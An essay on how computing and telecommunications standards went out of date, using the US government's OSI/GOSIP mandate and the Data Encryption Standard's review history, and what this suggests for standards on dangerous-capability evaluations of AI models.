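# How technical standards in computing and telecommunications went out of date, and what this teaches standards for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

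## What a technical standard is, and how one goes out of date

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets rules, methods or characteristics for repeated use. Standards fix the size of A4 paper, the shape of a USB plug, how a browser and a bank's server agree on an encryption key, and which tests a laboratory runs before it certifies a device as secure. In computing and telecommunications, the technology often changes faster than committees can write standards for it. Some standards were out of date before anyone had to follow them, and others kept methods in use long after engineers knew they were poor.

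Standards bodies and governments now face the same difficulty as they work on standards for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it, for example by building a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack. The older cases are worth studying in detail because those standards went wrong even though the people who wrote them were mostly competent.

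### How a standard gets made

Several kinds of organisation write standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1865. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's core protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency whose rules for federal computers have had influence far outside the government. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* counts 20,953 standards developed by ISO and 7,661 by the IETF.

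ISO/IEC Guide 2 (2004) defines a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context". *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written for NIST, quotes this definition together with a note that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". Standards lag behind technology in large part because a committee that follows this note waits until experts broadly agree before writing down what they know. Lane expects that AI standards will often come out after the technology has reached the market.

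The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define "consensus" as general agreement without sustained opposition, on a substantial issue, from any important part of the interests concerned. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

A new standard starts as a proposal, on which the committee's participating members normally vote for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five countries, depending on the size of the committee, must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft. ISO says the group's members act as independent experts, not national delegates. National members comment on the committee draft for eight to 16 weeks, and there may be several drafts before the committee's chair judges that there is consensus. All national bodies then have 12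 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, the text usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same majorities before publication. The committee can no longer change the technical content at that stage and files any new comments for the next review, so a development noticed in the final months has to wait for the next edition unless the vote fails.

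ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. Those figures match three tracks that committees could choose from until October 2026. In ISO's planning chart, the enquiry stage began a year before publication on both the 24-month and the 36-month track, and translation, voting, settling comments and final processing filled that year. The slower track gave the experts twelve more months to draft. In May 2026 ISO announced that a single limit would replace the tracks from 5 October (ISO, 2026). Under the new limit, the central office cancels any project that does not reach the final vote within 36 months, though one extension of up to 12 months is possible.

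The full process can take somewhat longer than these numbers suggest. The clock starts only when members have approved the proposal, and a committee may study a subject as a preliminary item for up to 24 months before that. The clock also stops for interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether they get the same result. This exemption is relevant to anyone who wants to standardise a test. A committee that used every allowance could publish more than six years after it first took up the subject. Delays are also common. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 7372 development timeline* (2024) describes a delay in revising a directory of trade data elements. The committee registered the revision in November 2023 with a target of 24 months. By the following February the project leader thought that was too short, and the committee extended the target to 36 months, with publication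 due in November 2026.

When the market need is urgent, a committee can move faster by issuing a Publicly Available Specification after a single eight-week ballot decided by simple majority. The IETF works by "rough consensus" and "running code", meaning that its participants want broad agreement and a working implementation, not a theoretical design. The World Bank contrasts this with ISO's two layers of consensus, first among experts and then among countries, which take more time but can represent more interests and tend to produce durable standards. The IETF's openness has limits in practice. In 2024, 80 percent of its participants came from Europe and North America, and the IETF estimates that people need 15 to 20 years of involvement before they feel they understand its processes well.

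### Standards that firms want and standards that limit harm

Firms adopt some standards without prompting and resist others as long as they can. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal explain the difference using two situations from game theory, the coordination game and the prisoners' dilemma.

Some standards solve a coordination problem. Suppose one firm makes plugs and another makes sockets, and each earns 2 if the shapes match and nothing if they do not. Each firm wants to use whatever shape the other has chosen, so neither needs an inspector to make it comply. Most standards that let products work together are of this kind, which is why companies pay their own engineers to write them. But such a standard can be very hard to leave, even though nobody enforces it. If a better shape would earn each firm 3 once both adopted it, a firm that switched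 alone would still earn nothing.

Now suppose two factories share a river. A filter costs its owner 3, and each filter makes the water cleaner by an amount worth 2 to each factory. If both factories install filters, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each factory is therefore better off without a filter whatever the other does, so neither installs one and both gain nothing. Standards that limit harm to others tend to create the same incentives, and they usually need outside pressure from a regulator, a large customer or public opinion.

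Pressure does not guarantee a standard, either. The World Bank gives the example of pesticides on rice. Governments around the world have set residue limits for 1,144 substances, while Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, has approved limits for 66.

Under a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, the developer pays for the tests and bears any delay they cause, while most of the protection goes to people outside the company. Developers have their own reasons to test, including reputation and legal liability, but these are weaker than a manufacturer's reasons for making plugs that fit standard sockets. Security standards often serve both compatibility and protection. Two computers must use the same encryption method to communicate, and a weak method puts their users at risk. A website that drops a weak method to protect its users may therefore lose visitors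 who still depend on it.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Most standards are voluntary. The World Bank explains that they become mandatory when laws or binding contracts adopt them. For example, the ITU's recommendations on radio are not binding until the ITU's Radio Regulations incorporate them by reference. Legislators like adopting standards because it spares them from writing the technical detail themselves.

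How the law cites the standard then determines which edition is binding. A dated reference cites one fixed edition, which stays binding even after the standards body publishes a better one. An undated reference cites whichever edition is current. This keeps the law up to date, but it also lets an unelected committee change what the law requires.

A government agency can get suppliers to follow a standard without any general law by requiring in its tenders that products conform to it. Suppliers that want the sale comply. If the buyer is big enough, the requirement can also change the products that other customers buy. A private company can do the same through its contracts.

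Audits are the least visible route, and perhaps the most important for lock-in. A company that wants to get a certificate or keep a customer has to satisfy an auditor, who needs something to check. An auditor can confirm in a minute, on a settings screen, that staff change their passwords every 90 days, but it is harder to confirm that attackers cannot guess those passwords. Auditors therefore have a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check, whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

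Each of these routes creates a second document, such as a statute, tender, contract or checklist, that cites the standard. When the standard changes, someone has to update that document too, and that person often works for a different organisation and has no particular reason to hurry.

### Obsolescence on publication and lock-in

A standard is obsolete on publication if its assumptions about technology no longer hold by the time people must follow it. In 1990 the US government began requiring its agencies to buy networking products built to a family of protocols called OSI, although many networks already ran on the rival TCP/IP. To avoid this problem, ISO and IEC require a committee to cancel a project or turn it into a different kind of document if it will finish so late that the market settles on another solution.

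Lock-in of bad practice happens when a standard, or the audits and laws that cite it, keeps a method in use after people know it is poor. For example, NIST advised in 2017 against forcing people to change their passwords regularly, but auditors continued to expect companies to require it of their staff.

The two failures call for different remedies. A faster committee would help with obsolescence on publication, but it would do much less about lock-in, where the experts may have changed their minds years ago but the statutes and checklists have not been updated. Speed could even make lock-in worse if it means laws cite a method before anyone has tried it for long.

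The seven histories that follow are all about standards that went wrong in some way. They can show how standards fail, and sometimes how they recover, but not how often they fail. Historians don't study most standards, and the World Bank wrote in its *World Development Report 2025* (2025) that "when they work, they are silent." The organisations in the World Bank's table issued more than 7,000 new or revised standards in 2024 alone.

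### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

An evaluation is a measurement, and a company can write one by itself in a week. A standard for evaluations would be an agreed document on how to take that measurement. People often confuse the two. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that companies and governments describe AI evaluations in the language of standards, which lends the evaluations the authority of a process based on consensus, domain experts and often a recognised body.

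Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how an AI model would help. For example, a criminal with ordinary programming skills might use a model to break into a water company's control systems. The evaluators divide the attack into steps, such as finding a flaw in the company's software and writing code to exploit it, and ask where the criminal would get stuck without help.

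They build a task set from the threat model. Some tasks have the AI model work alone, for instance in a mock network with a hidden file to steal. Others are used in an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Both kinds of task are proxies for the real harm, and they may be poor ones. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, passed the bar exam, and point out that passing the exam is different from working as a lawyer.

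The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do in the test. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools and more time, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. They do this because a model with a low score may still have the ability. The evaluators may have failed to bring it out, and a patient criminal might succeed where they did not.

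Then the evaluators compute a score, and the counting rule can matter as much as the model. Suppose the model breaks into the mock network on 5 percent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*, or about 40 percent for ten attempts and 92 percent for fifty. The right figure depends on the threat model, particularly on whether a real attacker gets fifty tries or sets off an alarm with the first.

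Next, the company or regulator compares the score with a threshold it should have set beforehand, say 20 percent. The imaginary model is above the threshold if evaluators count ten attempts and well below it if they count one. In the last step, the company uses the result to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, or hold it back.

A standard could specify any of these steps, and some may go out of date faster than others. The account of how criminals get into a water company may stay accurate for years, while a mock network that this year's models can't break into may be easy for next year's.

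### Wording, editions and end dates

The people who draft a standard can partly control how it ages by how they word it. Prescriptive wording specifies the method. For example, it might require the developer to run a set list of forty break-in tasks, with ten attempts at each. Performance-based wording specifies the result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require the developer to show that the model gives a person of ordinary skill no substantial help in breaking into a utility. The prescriptive requirement is easy to check but can easily go out of date. The performance-based one can survive a change of technology, but judging whether the developer's evidence is good enough takes more expertise than working through a checklist.

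Versioning means issuing a standard in identified editions, with rules on which edition applies and when older ones stop counting. The rules matter most, because a new edition can change very little if laws and contracts keep citing the old one. Updating a standard can also be slow. ISO/IEC issue corrections only for errors and ambiguities introduced by accident, never for information that has gone out of date since publication. An outdated text needs an amendment or a full revision, and both go back through drafting and voting. For a document that will need frequent changes, a committee can ask for a maintenance agency, a standing group that may be given authority to update the text.

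A review clause requires somebody to re-examine a rule on a set date, but the rule stays in force meanwhile. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it. ISO and IEC use both. From May 2027, every ISO International Standard will have a "stability date", at most five years away for a first edition, by which the committee must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw it. The standard stays in force until the committee acts to end it. Each confirmation can add up to 12 years, and the committee may confirm the standard as often as it likes. A Publicly Available Specification lapses automatically after at most six years unless the committee first converts it into another type of document.

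## Networking: the US government mandate for OSI protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between machines. To transfer a file, for example, two computers must use the same convention for marking where the file begins, numbering its pieces and requesting any that are missing. In the 1970s manufacturers had their own conventions. Boland (1989), in *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile Users' Guide*, a handbook for federal buyers, recalls that engineers had to develop a special interface between any two machines. Connecting *n* kinds of machine this way requires *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, or 10 for five kinds and 190 for twenty. With a common protocol, each kind needs only one implementation.

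In the late 1970s ISO began writing a complete family of common protocols, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The telephone administrations started separately through a committee called the CCITT, now part of the ITU, and arrived at standards based on the same architecture. This architecture has seven layers, and each does one job and relies on the layer below. The lowest three carry data across one or more networks, the fourth gets it reliably from one end to the other, and the top three serve the programs people use, such as mail. Engineers can therefore replace a cable network with a telephone link without rewriting the mail program.

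The rival protocol family, TCP/IP, did much the same job with four layers. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for it. Researchers began developing early versions on the agency's experimental network in 1977, according to *Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996).

### Writing first or building first

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a paper that draws lessons from internet history for AI agents, describes how OSI's committees aimed to finish the specifications before implementations existed. An ISO text went through three drafts before it became an International Standard, and the CCITT worked in four-year programmes. Members often settled disagreements by keeping everyone's options in the standard. Two products could then follow the same standard exactly and still fail to work together because their makers had implemented different options.

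To deal with this, vendors and users met in workshops after the standards were complete and agreed on which options to build. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began hosting the most prominent workshop in 1983. *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) Transition Strategy* (Laxen, 1993), a US Navy officer's thesis, lists seven steps from the OSI model to deployment, with products as the fifth.

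The internet's engineers built products much earlier in the standards process. *ATM Networks*, a 1998 paper on a later networking technology, calls their philosophy "build before you standardize". Someone wrote a program and published a description of the protocol, then other people wrote their own programs from the description and tried to connect them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet* describes the resulting rule as requiring "multiple interoperable implementations", with a very slow progression from experimental to mandatory status. The second implementation is the useful one because its programmers have only the description to work from, so they soon find out what it leaves out.

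OSI's supporters tested their work against standards that committees had already agreed on, and any fault they found had to go back through the committees. Vendors demonstrated OSI software in public in 1984 and 1985, and the Bureau helped set up a network on which vendors could test their products against each other.

### What agencies had to buy

The US Defense Department made TCP/IP compulsory department-wide in 1982, but senior officials there expected OSI to replace it, as did many people outside government. In a July 1987 memo quoted in History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*, Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, set out a plan to make OSI the department's "sole mandatory" protocol family two years after it became a federal standard. In the same memo, he classed the OSI protocols as experimental because there was so little operational experience with them.

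By then representatives of 19 government organisations were writing a purchasing specification. OSI contained far more protocols than any one buyer could use, so the representatives chose a subset, or profile, called the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). NIST issued it in August 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146. It took effect in February 1989, and from 15 August 1990 agencies had to cite it in their tenders and contracts.

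In the autumn of 1990, an agency that wanted to link two offices so that staff could exchange messages and files had to ask for OSI's mail protocol, MHS, and its file-transfer protocol, FTAM. It also had to ask for specified OSI transport and network protocols to run beneath them. For the physical network, GOSIP covered four technologies: Ethernet, token bus, token ring and X.25, which the telephone companies used for long-distance data.

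The agency could also ask for TCP/IP in the same contract. The second version, FIPS 146-1, published as NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), required agencies to buy OSI "in addition to any other requirements" and let them go on buying other protocols "for the indefinite future". An agency head could waive the standard if it would harm the agency's mission or cause a large cost that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. Some readers took the policy to be much stronger. *GOSIP Overview*, a government contractor's briefing from 1991, said that GOSIP marked the retirement of TCP/IP.

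FIPS 146-1 came out in April 1991 and added remote login, a format for office documents, digital telephone lines and a routing protocol. Agencies had to start asking for these eighteen months later, in October 1992. The new version also corrected the first, which by April 1991 had been compulsory for almost eight months. NIST dropped a rule that government mail systems must be able to route messages by a person's name, so a wider range of products complied. It also changed the structure of network addresses to fit routing standards that ISO was still developing.

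### Which products existed

Boland told buyers in August 1989 that products with the functions in the first version of the profile were "currently available". NIST wrote a little more cautiously in 1991 that everything in the profile either existed as a standard product or was "close enough to market" for vendors to offer it. That same year, *GOSIP Overview* found "only a smattering" of certified products, which it described as immature and not fully tested.

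These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a vendor could sell an OSI product long before a laboratory had certified it. NIST had hoped to have an approved testing policy by August 1990, when GOSIP became compulsory, but in April 1991 the policy was still only a proposed standard. NIST's later register of tested products, *Validated Products List* (Kailey, 1995), includes an AT&T interface for X.25 networks with a provisional registration dated 9 April 1991. Cisco registered X.25 software for several of its routers in August 1993. The register covers only products whose certificates or test reports were still current, so other products may have been registered earlier.

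Officials knew that few OSI products were on the market. One of the standard's aims was to stimulate their development, and *GOSIP Overview* projected that the government would have $22.5 billion for procurement in fiscal 1992. The plan partly worked. By July 1995 the entries for tested products filled more than eighty pages of the register, but NIST had removed the requirement to buy them two months earlier.

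### Why the networks stayed on TCP/IP

The mandate covered only what agencies bought, so an agency could comply fully by buying OSI software and never switching it on. Many network administrators resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, which they knew better and could get more easily, according to a history of the period quoted in the message that Auerbach (2022) was answering in *GOSIP & compliance*.

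Offices had little reason to switch OSI on. Networking is a coordination problem, like the plugs and sockets described earlier, and an office that moved to OSI mail by itself would have had few people to write to. Mulvenna and Boland explain how TCP/IP had built up its lead. DARPA paid to include it in Berkeley's version of UNIX in 1981, and Sun Microsystems distributed the source code in 1982. The National Science Foundation then funded regional networks and a national backbone that used TCP/IP. By January 1996 the internet had an estimated 40,000 networks and 20 million users.

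OSI's own promoters ran into the same difficulty. In 1987 the Corporation for Open Systems, a body set up to test and promote OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network because its computer supplier, Sun, did not yet support OSI. By the early 1990s, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP*, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP.

A gradual migration might still have been possible if someone had planned for it. Laxen complains that ISO's committees deliberately avoided mentioning or accommodating any technology outside OSI, and that the federal standard gave almost no guidance on moving from old systems to new ones. Even the 1984 and 1988 versions of OSI software had unresolved problems working together. A common federal profile also didn't guarantee communication with other governments. At least nine other countries had their own profiles, and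 some had chosen incompatible approaches for the layers that carry data between networks.

To keep GOSIP up to date, NIST planned regular new versions, each with a date on which its additions became compulsory. These versions could add to OSI, but they could hardly correct the original decision that agencies should buy it, because the preferred sources excluded "protocols, however mature, that are not a part of the international standards process". NIST would borrow from American national or military standards only as a last resort, and meant to replace anything it borrowed with an international standard later.

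That question went to a separate panel of nine federal officials. When the panel started work in 1993, NIST acknowledged in *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* that OSI had fewer commercial products than TCP/IP, and that many agencies had invested heavily in TCP/IP. The panel concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. Bradner (1994), a senior IETF participant, wrote in the column *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* of being especially pleased by the draft report's recommendation that IETF standards count equally with those of the recognised international bodies.

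In May 1995 the government adopted FIPS 146-2, announced in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). The government stopped requiring agencies to specify GOSIP and told them to use "open, voluntary standards", naming the IETF alongside ISO and the ITU. This reversal came four years and nine months after GOSIP became compulsory. The government withdrew what remained of the standard in 1998.

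### Did the committees lose to the engineers?

There is a lot of truth in the common account that practical engineers beat a slow committee, but it is incomplete. Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) argues that most standards that start out in a committee "end up on the scrapheap" because committees drive away good engineers and include everyone's ideas. This explains OSI's surplus of options well. But Lampson's examples of failure also include IPv6 and an early form of IPsec, both of which came from the IETF. IPv6 seems a harsh choice, since it now carries a large share of internet traffic. OSI also had plenty of engineers. AT&T, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment all took part in NIST's workshop.

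TCP/IP did not win in a free market either. Public money paid for much of the research, for putting the software into Berkeley UNIX and for the backbone network, so many users got TCP/IP with a computer they were buying anyway. OSI vendors had to recover their development costs from customers. The historian Andrew Russell has argued that OSI was in an important sense the more open project. The internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department, according to Andrew Sullivan's summary of the argument in a message quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026). Russell himself called openness OSI's "founding justification, noblest aim, and fatal flaw" (quoted in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2026). If he is right, OSI was slow partly because it included more people, and a faster process would have had to exclude some of them.

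OSI also had technical merits. Internet mail originally carried only plain text and needed a later extension for attachments, and the internet's file-transfer protocol moved only whole files. The clearest example is OSI's longer addresses. In August 1994 the government offered the panel's report for download over both internet and OSI protocols, and NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994) gave instructions for each. The internet address was 129.6.48.100, which is 32 bits long. The OSI address ran to 40 hexadecimal digits, or 160 bits. The OSI address was hard to type, but 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the internet later ran short of them.

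Some of the ideas survived. Websites still prove their identity with certificates in the X.509 format, which came from the OSI work. Lampson calls it the only part of OSI networking to survive, although *From TCP/IP to MCP* notes that other OSI-derived standards are still used in niches. Auerbach, who sold internet software at the time, thinks that OSI had many interesting ideas in indecipherable documents, and that people too often ignored those ideas because of hostility within the IETF.

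### Requiring a standard before anyone has used it

The US government also successfully imposed TCP/IP by order. In January 1983 DARPA required every computer on its research networks to use TCP/IP, and the older protocol permanently stopped working on the ARPANET, the main network. *E Pluribus ENUM* quotes Robert Kahn, who co-invented TCP/IP, crediting the order with speeding up the network's growth. So being a mandate does not by itself explain why GOSIP failed. The 1983 order differed from GOSIP in at least three ways: working software already existed, the order required use of the protocol, and DARPA controlled the networks. Comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

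In the mid-1980s the US Air Force ran a large tender for local networks, built mostly on TCP/IP, that required commercial products shown to work together. Auerbach, who worked on the winning bid, recalls that the bidders had to build extensive test networks to prove this. A rival protested and the programme collapsed, but Auerbach believes it still helped to make TCP/IP commercially viable. Like GOSIP, the tender only set requirements for purchasing. If Auerbach is right, such requirements can move a market when working products exist, which suggests that the lack of working products hurt GOSIP more than not requiring agencies to use what they bought. The evidence is limited, because it is the recollection of one participant with a stake in the outcome.

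A stricter mandate would probably have made things worse. If agencies had been required to run OSI in August 1990, they would have had to replace working networks with products that few laboratories had tested. Letting agencies keep TCP/IP made GOSIP easy to ignore, but it also meant that the mistake did fairly little harm.

Changing how NIST set the compulsory date would have been more promising. NIST's advisers checked whether vendors expected to have products ready when each new version came out or soon after, but the protocols then became compulsory on a fixed date whether or not the products existed. NIST could instead have made each protocol compulsory only after, say, two independent products had passed a test of working together. The OSI mail requirement would then not have taken effect until OSI mail systems existed, and agencies would have lost little in the meantime. Such a rule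 does favour whatever people have already built, which in this case was the family of protocols that DARPA had been funding since the 1970s.

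## Encryption: a 56-bit key reviewed every five years

Unlike GOSIP, which became compulsory before its products were ready, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) worked well from the start. The same agency issued it in 1977 as FIPS 46, and it became the most widely used cipher in the world, but it was hard to retire. The agency had promised to review DES every five years and completed four reviews, but it withdrew the standard only in 2005, seven years after a campaign group had built a machine that could break it in days.

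### Keys and exhaustive search

A cipher scrambles data using a key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. In DES, the procedure is public and only the key is secret. The cipher puts each 64-bit block of data through 16 rounds of substitution and rearrangement. Anyone with the same key can reverse the rounds to recover the data. A DES key has 64 bits, but eight of them only help to detect errors, so an attacker has to find the other 56.

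An attacker can always try every key in turn, which cryptographers call exhaustive search. The right key is seldom hard to recognise, because a bank transfer or an email usually starts with a predictable heading. Cryptographers consider a cipher good if no attack works better than exhaustive search. The security of a good cipher depends on how many keys there are and how fast an attacker can test them.

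A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. On average, an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them, or 3.6 × 10^16. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, built a machine that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying half the keys takes about 400,000 seconds, or a little over four and a half days.

Each added bit doubles the work of searching for a key. The same machine would have needed about nine days to find a 57-bit key, more than three years for a 64-bit key and about 6 × 10^19 years for a 128-bit key. It would have found a 40-bit key, the usual limit for software that US companies exported in the 1990s, in six seconds.

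### The objection to 56 bits

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public for cipher designs in 1973 and received none that met its criteria. It asked again in 1974, and IBM submitted the design that became DES. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history that William Burr prepared around 2000, describes the two main objections that followed.

The National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated the design of DES for the Bureau and recommended changes to its substitution tables. The changes strengthened DES against attacks that were not public at the time, though some critics suspected they hid a weakness. The NSA's influence on key length was less benign. A US Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

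The other objection was to the key length. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, argued that someone with about $20 million could build a special-purpose computer to search all the keys. Others thought it would cost ten times as much. Morris and two colleagues at Bell Laboratories studied the question in 1977 and saw little safety margin at either cost.

The arithmetic supports them. A tenfold difference in cost is equivalent to only 3.3 bits of key length, since 2^3.3 is about 10. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in five years. So the two sides were arguing about a delay of roughly one review period.

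The Bureau replied that DES was adequate against any practical attack for its expected life of 15 years, and that it would review the standard every five years. The critics still objected that encrypted data could stay sensitive for longer than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once many people used it.

### Four reviews and a withdrawal

NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) gives the outcome of each review. The Bureau completed the first review in 1983 and reaffirmed DES. By then DES was also an American national standard, and the financial industry used it widely. Diffie and Hellman's estimate was public, but nobody had publicly built a search machine. The second review, completed in 1987, reaffirmed DES again with minor editorial changes.

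The third review, in 1993, is much harder to defend. DES had already outlasted its expected 15-year life. That summer Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine with 57,600 special chips, which would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. Wiener had no plans to build it, but he based the design on mature technology to avoid guessing about future chips. NIST reaffirmed DES anyway, and for the first time allowed agencies to run it in software as well as hardware. It believed the key was long enough for the remaining life of the standard, and said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998.

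In January 1996 Matt Blaze, Diffie, Wiener and four others published a report on minimum key lengths for commercial use. They estimated that a corporate department with $300,000 to spend on custom chips could find a DES key in three hours, and that an intelligence agency with $300 million could find one in 12 seconds. They recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, keys need about 13 more bits after 20 years to give the same protection, which accounts for most of the 15-bit difference.

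To demonstrate what had so far only been estimated, the company RSA Data Security published messages encrypted with DES and offered prizes for the keys. In 1997 volunteers using a large network of ordinary computers found the first key in about five months. Early in 1998 another network took about 40 days. That July the EFF's machine, which NIST says cost about $130,000, took 56 hours. It tested 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after covering only a quarter of the possibilities, which was a little lucky. In January 1999 the machine and a network of nearly 100,000 computers together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

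NIST completed the fourth review that autumn and reissued the standard as FIPS 46-3. The new edition made Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys, the preferred method and allowed single DES only for older systems. NIST wrote that it could "no longer support the use of single DES for many applications". Agencies buying equipment to work with an older system were to choose Triple DES products where feasible and run them in single-DES mode, so that they could switch later without buying new equipment.

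In July 2004 NIST proposed, in *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004), to withdraw the DES standard and permit DES only as a component of Triple DES. The withdrawal followed on 19 May 2005. Agencies then had two more years to stop using DES products that government-approved laboratories had already tested.

### Why the reviews kept renewing DES

The gaps between reviews were six, four, six and six years, close to the promised five, so missed reviews do not explain why the standard went out of date. The reviewers also had the main facts about exhaustive search.

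DES kept being renewed largely because so many users already depended on it. The American financial industry relied almost entirely on DES to encrypt transactions. Landau, a historian of the standard, notes that civilian satellite links also used it and that a variant protected UNIX passwords. A bank that changed ciphers alone would have cut itself off from the others, the same coordination problem that kept offices on TCP/IP. Critics had predicted this problem in the 1970s, and each renewal made it worse because buyers took it as a sign that DES was safe to install.

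NIST also had no approved successor to offer, so in 1983, 1987 and 1993 the practical choice was between keeping DES and leaving agencies with no standard cipher for unclassified data. But NIST could have approved Triple DES years before 1999. The Bureau and IBM's chief designer knew in the 1970s that users could apply DES three times to lengthen the key, though the Bureau chose not to stress this in its public reply. Triple DES took about three times as long to run, which mattered for some uses, but a bank could have accepted that for large transfers.

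The government's interests conflicted too. The NSA advised NIST on how to protect American data, but it also intercepted foreign communications, which is easier when ciphers are weak. Before the 1987 review, it had offered to replace DES with its own secret designs, and businesses objected. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key but let the government obtain a copy of each key under legal authority. Officials therefore had a stronger cipher to offer in 1993, but this condition made it unacceptable to most users of DES. Much of the NSA's advice was secret, so it is hard to establish how far these interests influenced each renewal.

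I would not put all the weight on interests, however, because the review clause was also badly designed.

The five-year review rule required NIST to assess whether DES was still adequate, without defining "adequate". NIST also promised to review DES after any technological breakthrough, but never specified what would count as one. Suppose the 1977 text had required NIST to start choosing a successor as soon as a credible design could find a key within a day for under $1 million. Wiener's design would have come very close to that limit in 1993, and NIST could have begun its search four years earlier than it did. Banks could have kept using DES in the meantime, because the trigger would have started work on a replacement without withdrawing the old cipher. A committee reviewing an AI capability test would need a similar threshold, agreed before anyone had a stake in the result.

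### The Advanced Encryption Standard

In 1997 NIST began an open contest to choose DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Of the 21 designs submitted, 15 met the initial criteria, and cryptographers around the world attacked them in public. NIST narrowed the field to five in August 1999 and chose the design of two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. It published the standard as FIPS 197 in 2001. The open process made it much harder to suspect a secret weakness like the one critics had feared in DES.

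DES offered only one key length, while AES allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A user who becomes worried about the shortest can move to the longest without waiting for a new standard. The change requires fairly little extra computation, since the 256-bit version uses 14 rounds and the 128-bit version uses ten.

Even the shortest AES key has 72 more bits than a DES key. If search machines kept doubling in speed every 18 months, a 128-bit key would take 108 years, until about 2106, to become as weak as a DES key was in 1998. That date is only illustrative, but a tenfold error in the cost of a machine would again move it by only five years, which in 1977 was a third of DES's expected life.

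The rounds provide a second margin. Cryptographers test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Before 2026, their best attacks on 128-bit AES reached seven of the ten rounds, excluding attacks that were barely faster than exhaustive search. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models found new weaknesses in such reduced versions. No production system was at risk, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). With this margin, users can learn that attacks are improving while they still have time to respond.

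Triple DES became outdated sooner than its key length suggested. Around 2000, NIST cited an estimate that a cipher with a 112-bit key should be secure until about 2050, but it stopped allowing agencies to encrypt new data with Triple DES after 2023. One reason was that Triple DES lengthened the key but kept DES's 64-bit blocks, which begin to leak information when a key of any length encrypts a very large amount of data.

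### The factoring records of September 2026

DES and AES require both parties to have the same key. Public-key methods let two strangers on the internet agree on one. The best known is RSA, in which the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number, meaning recover the primes, can work out the private key. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA needs far longer keys than DES or AES. NIST rates a 2048-bit RSA key about as strong as a 112-bit key for a cipher like AES.

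Researchers measure progress in factoring on a list of challenge numbers that RSA's makers published in 1991. Schneier (2020) reported in *RSA-250 Factored* that the record was 829 bits and that the computation took the equivalent of one processor core running for roughly 2,700 years. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number named for its 260 decimal digits. A member of the 2020 team told Scientific American, in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that such a number should take about three times as much computation as the previous record.

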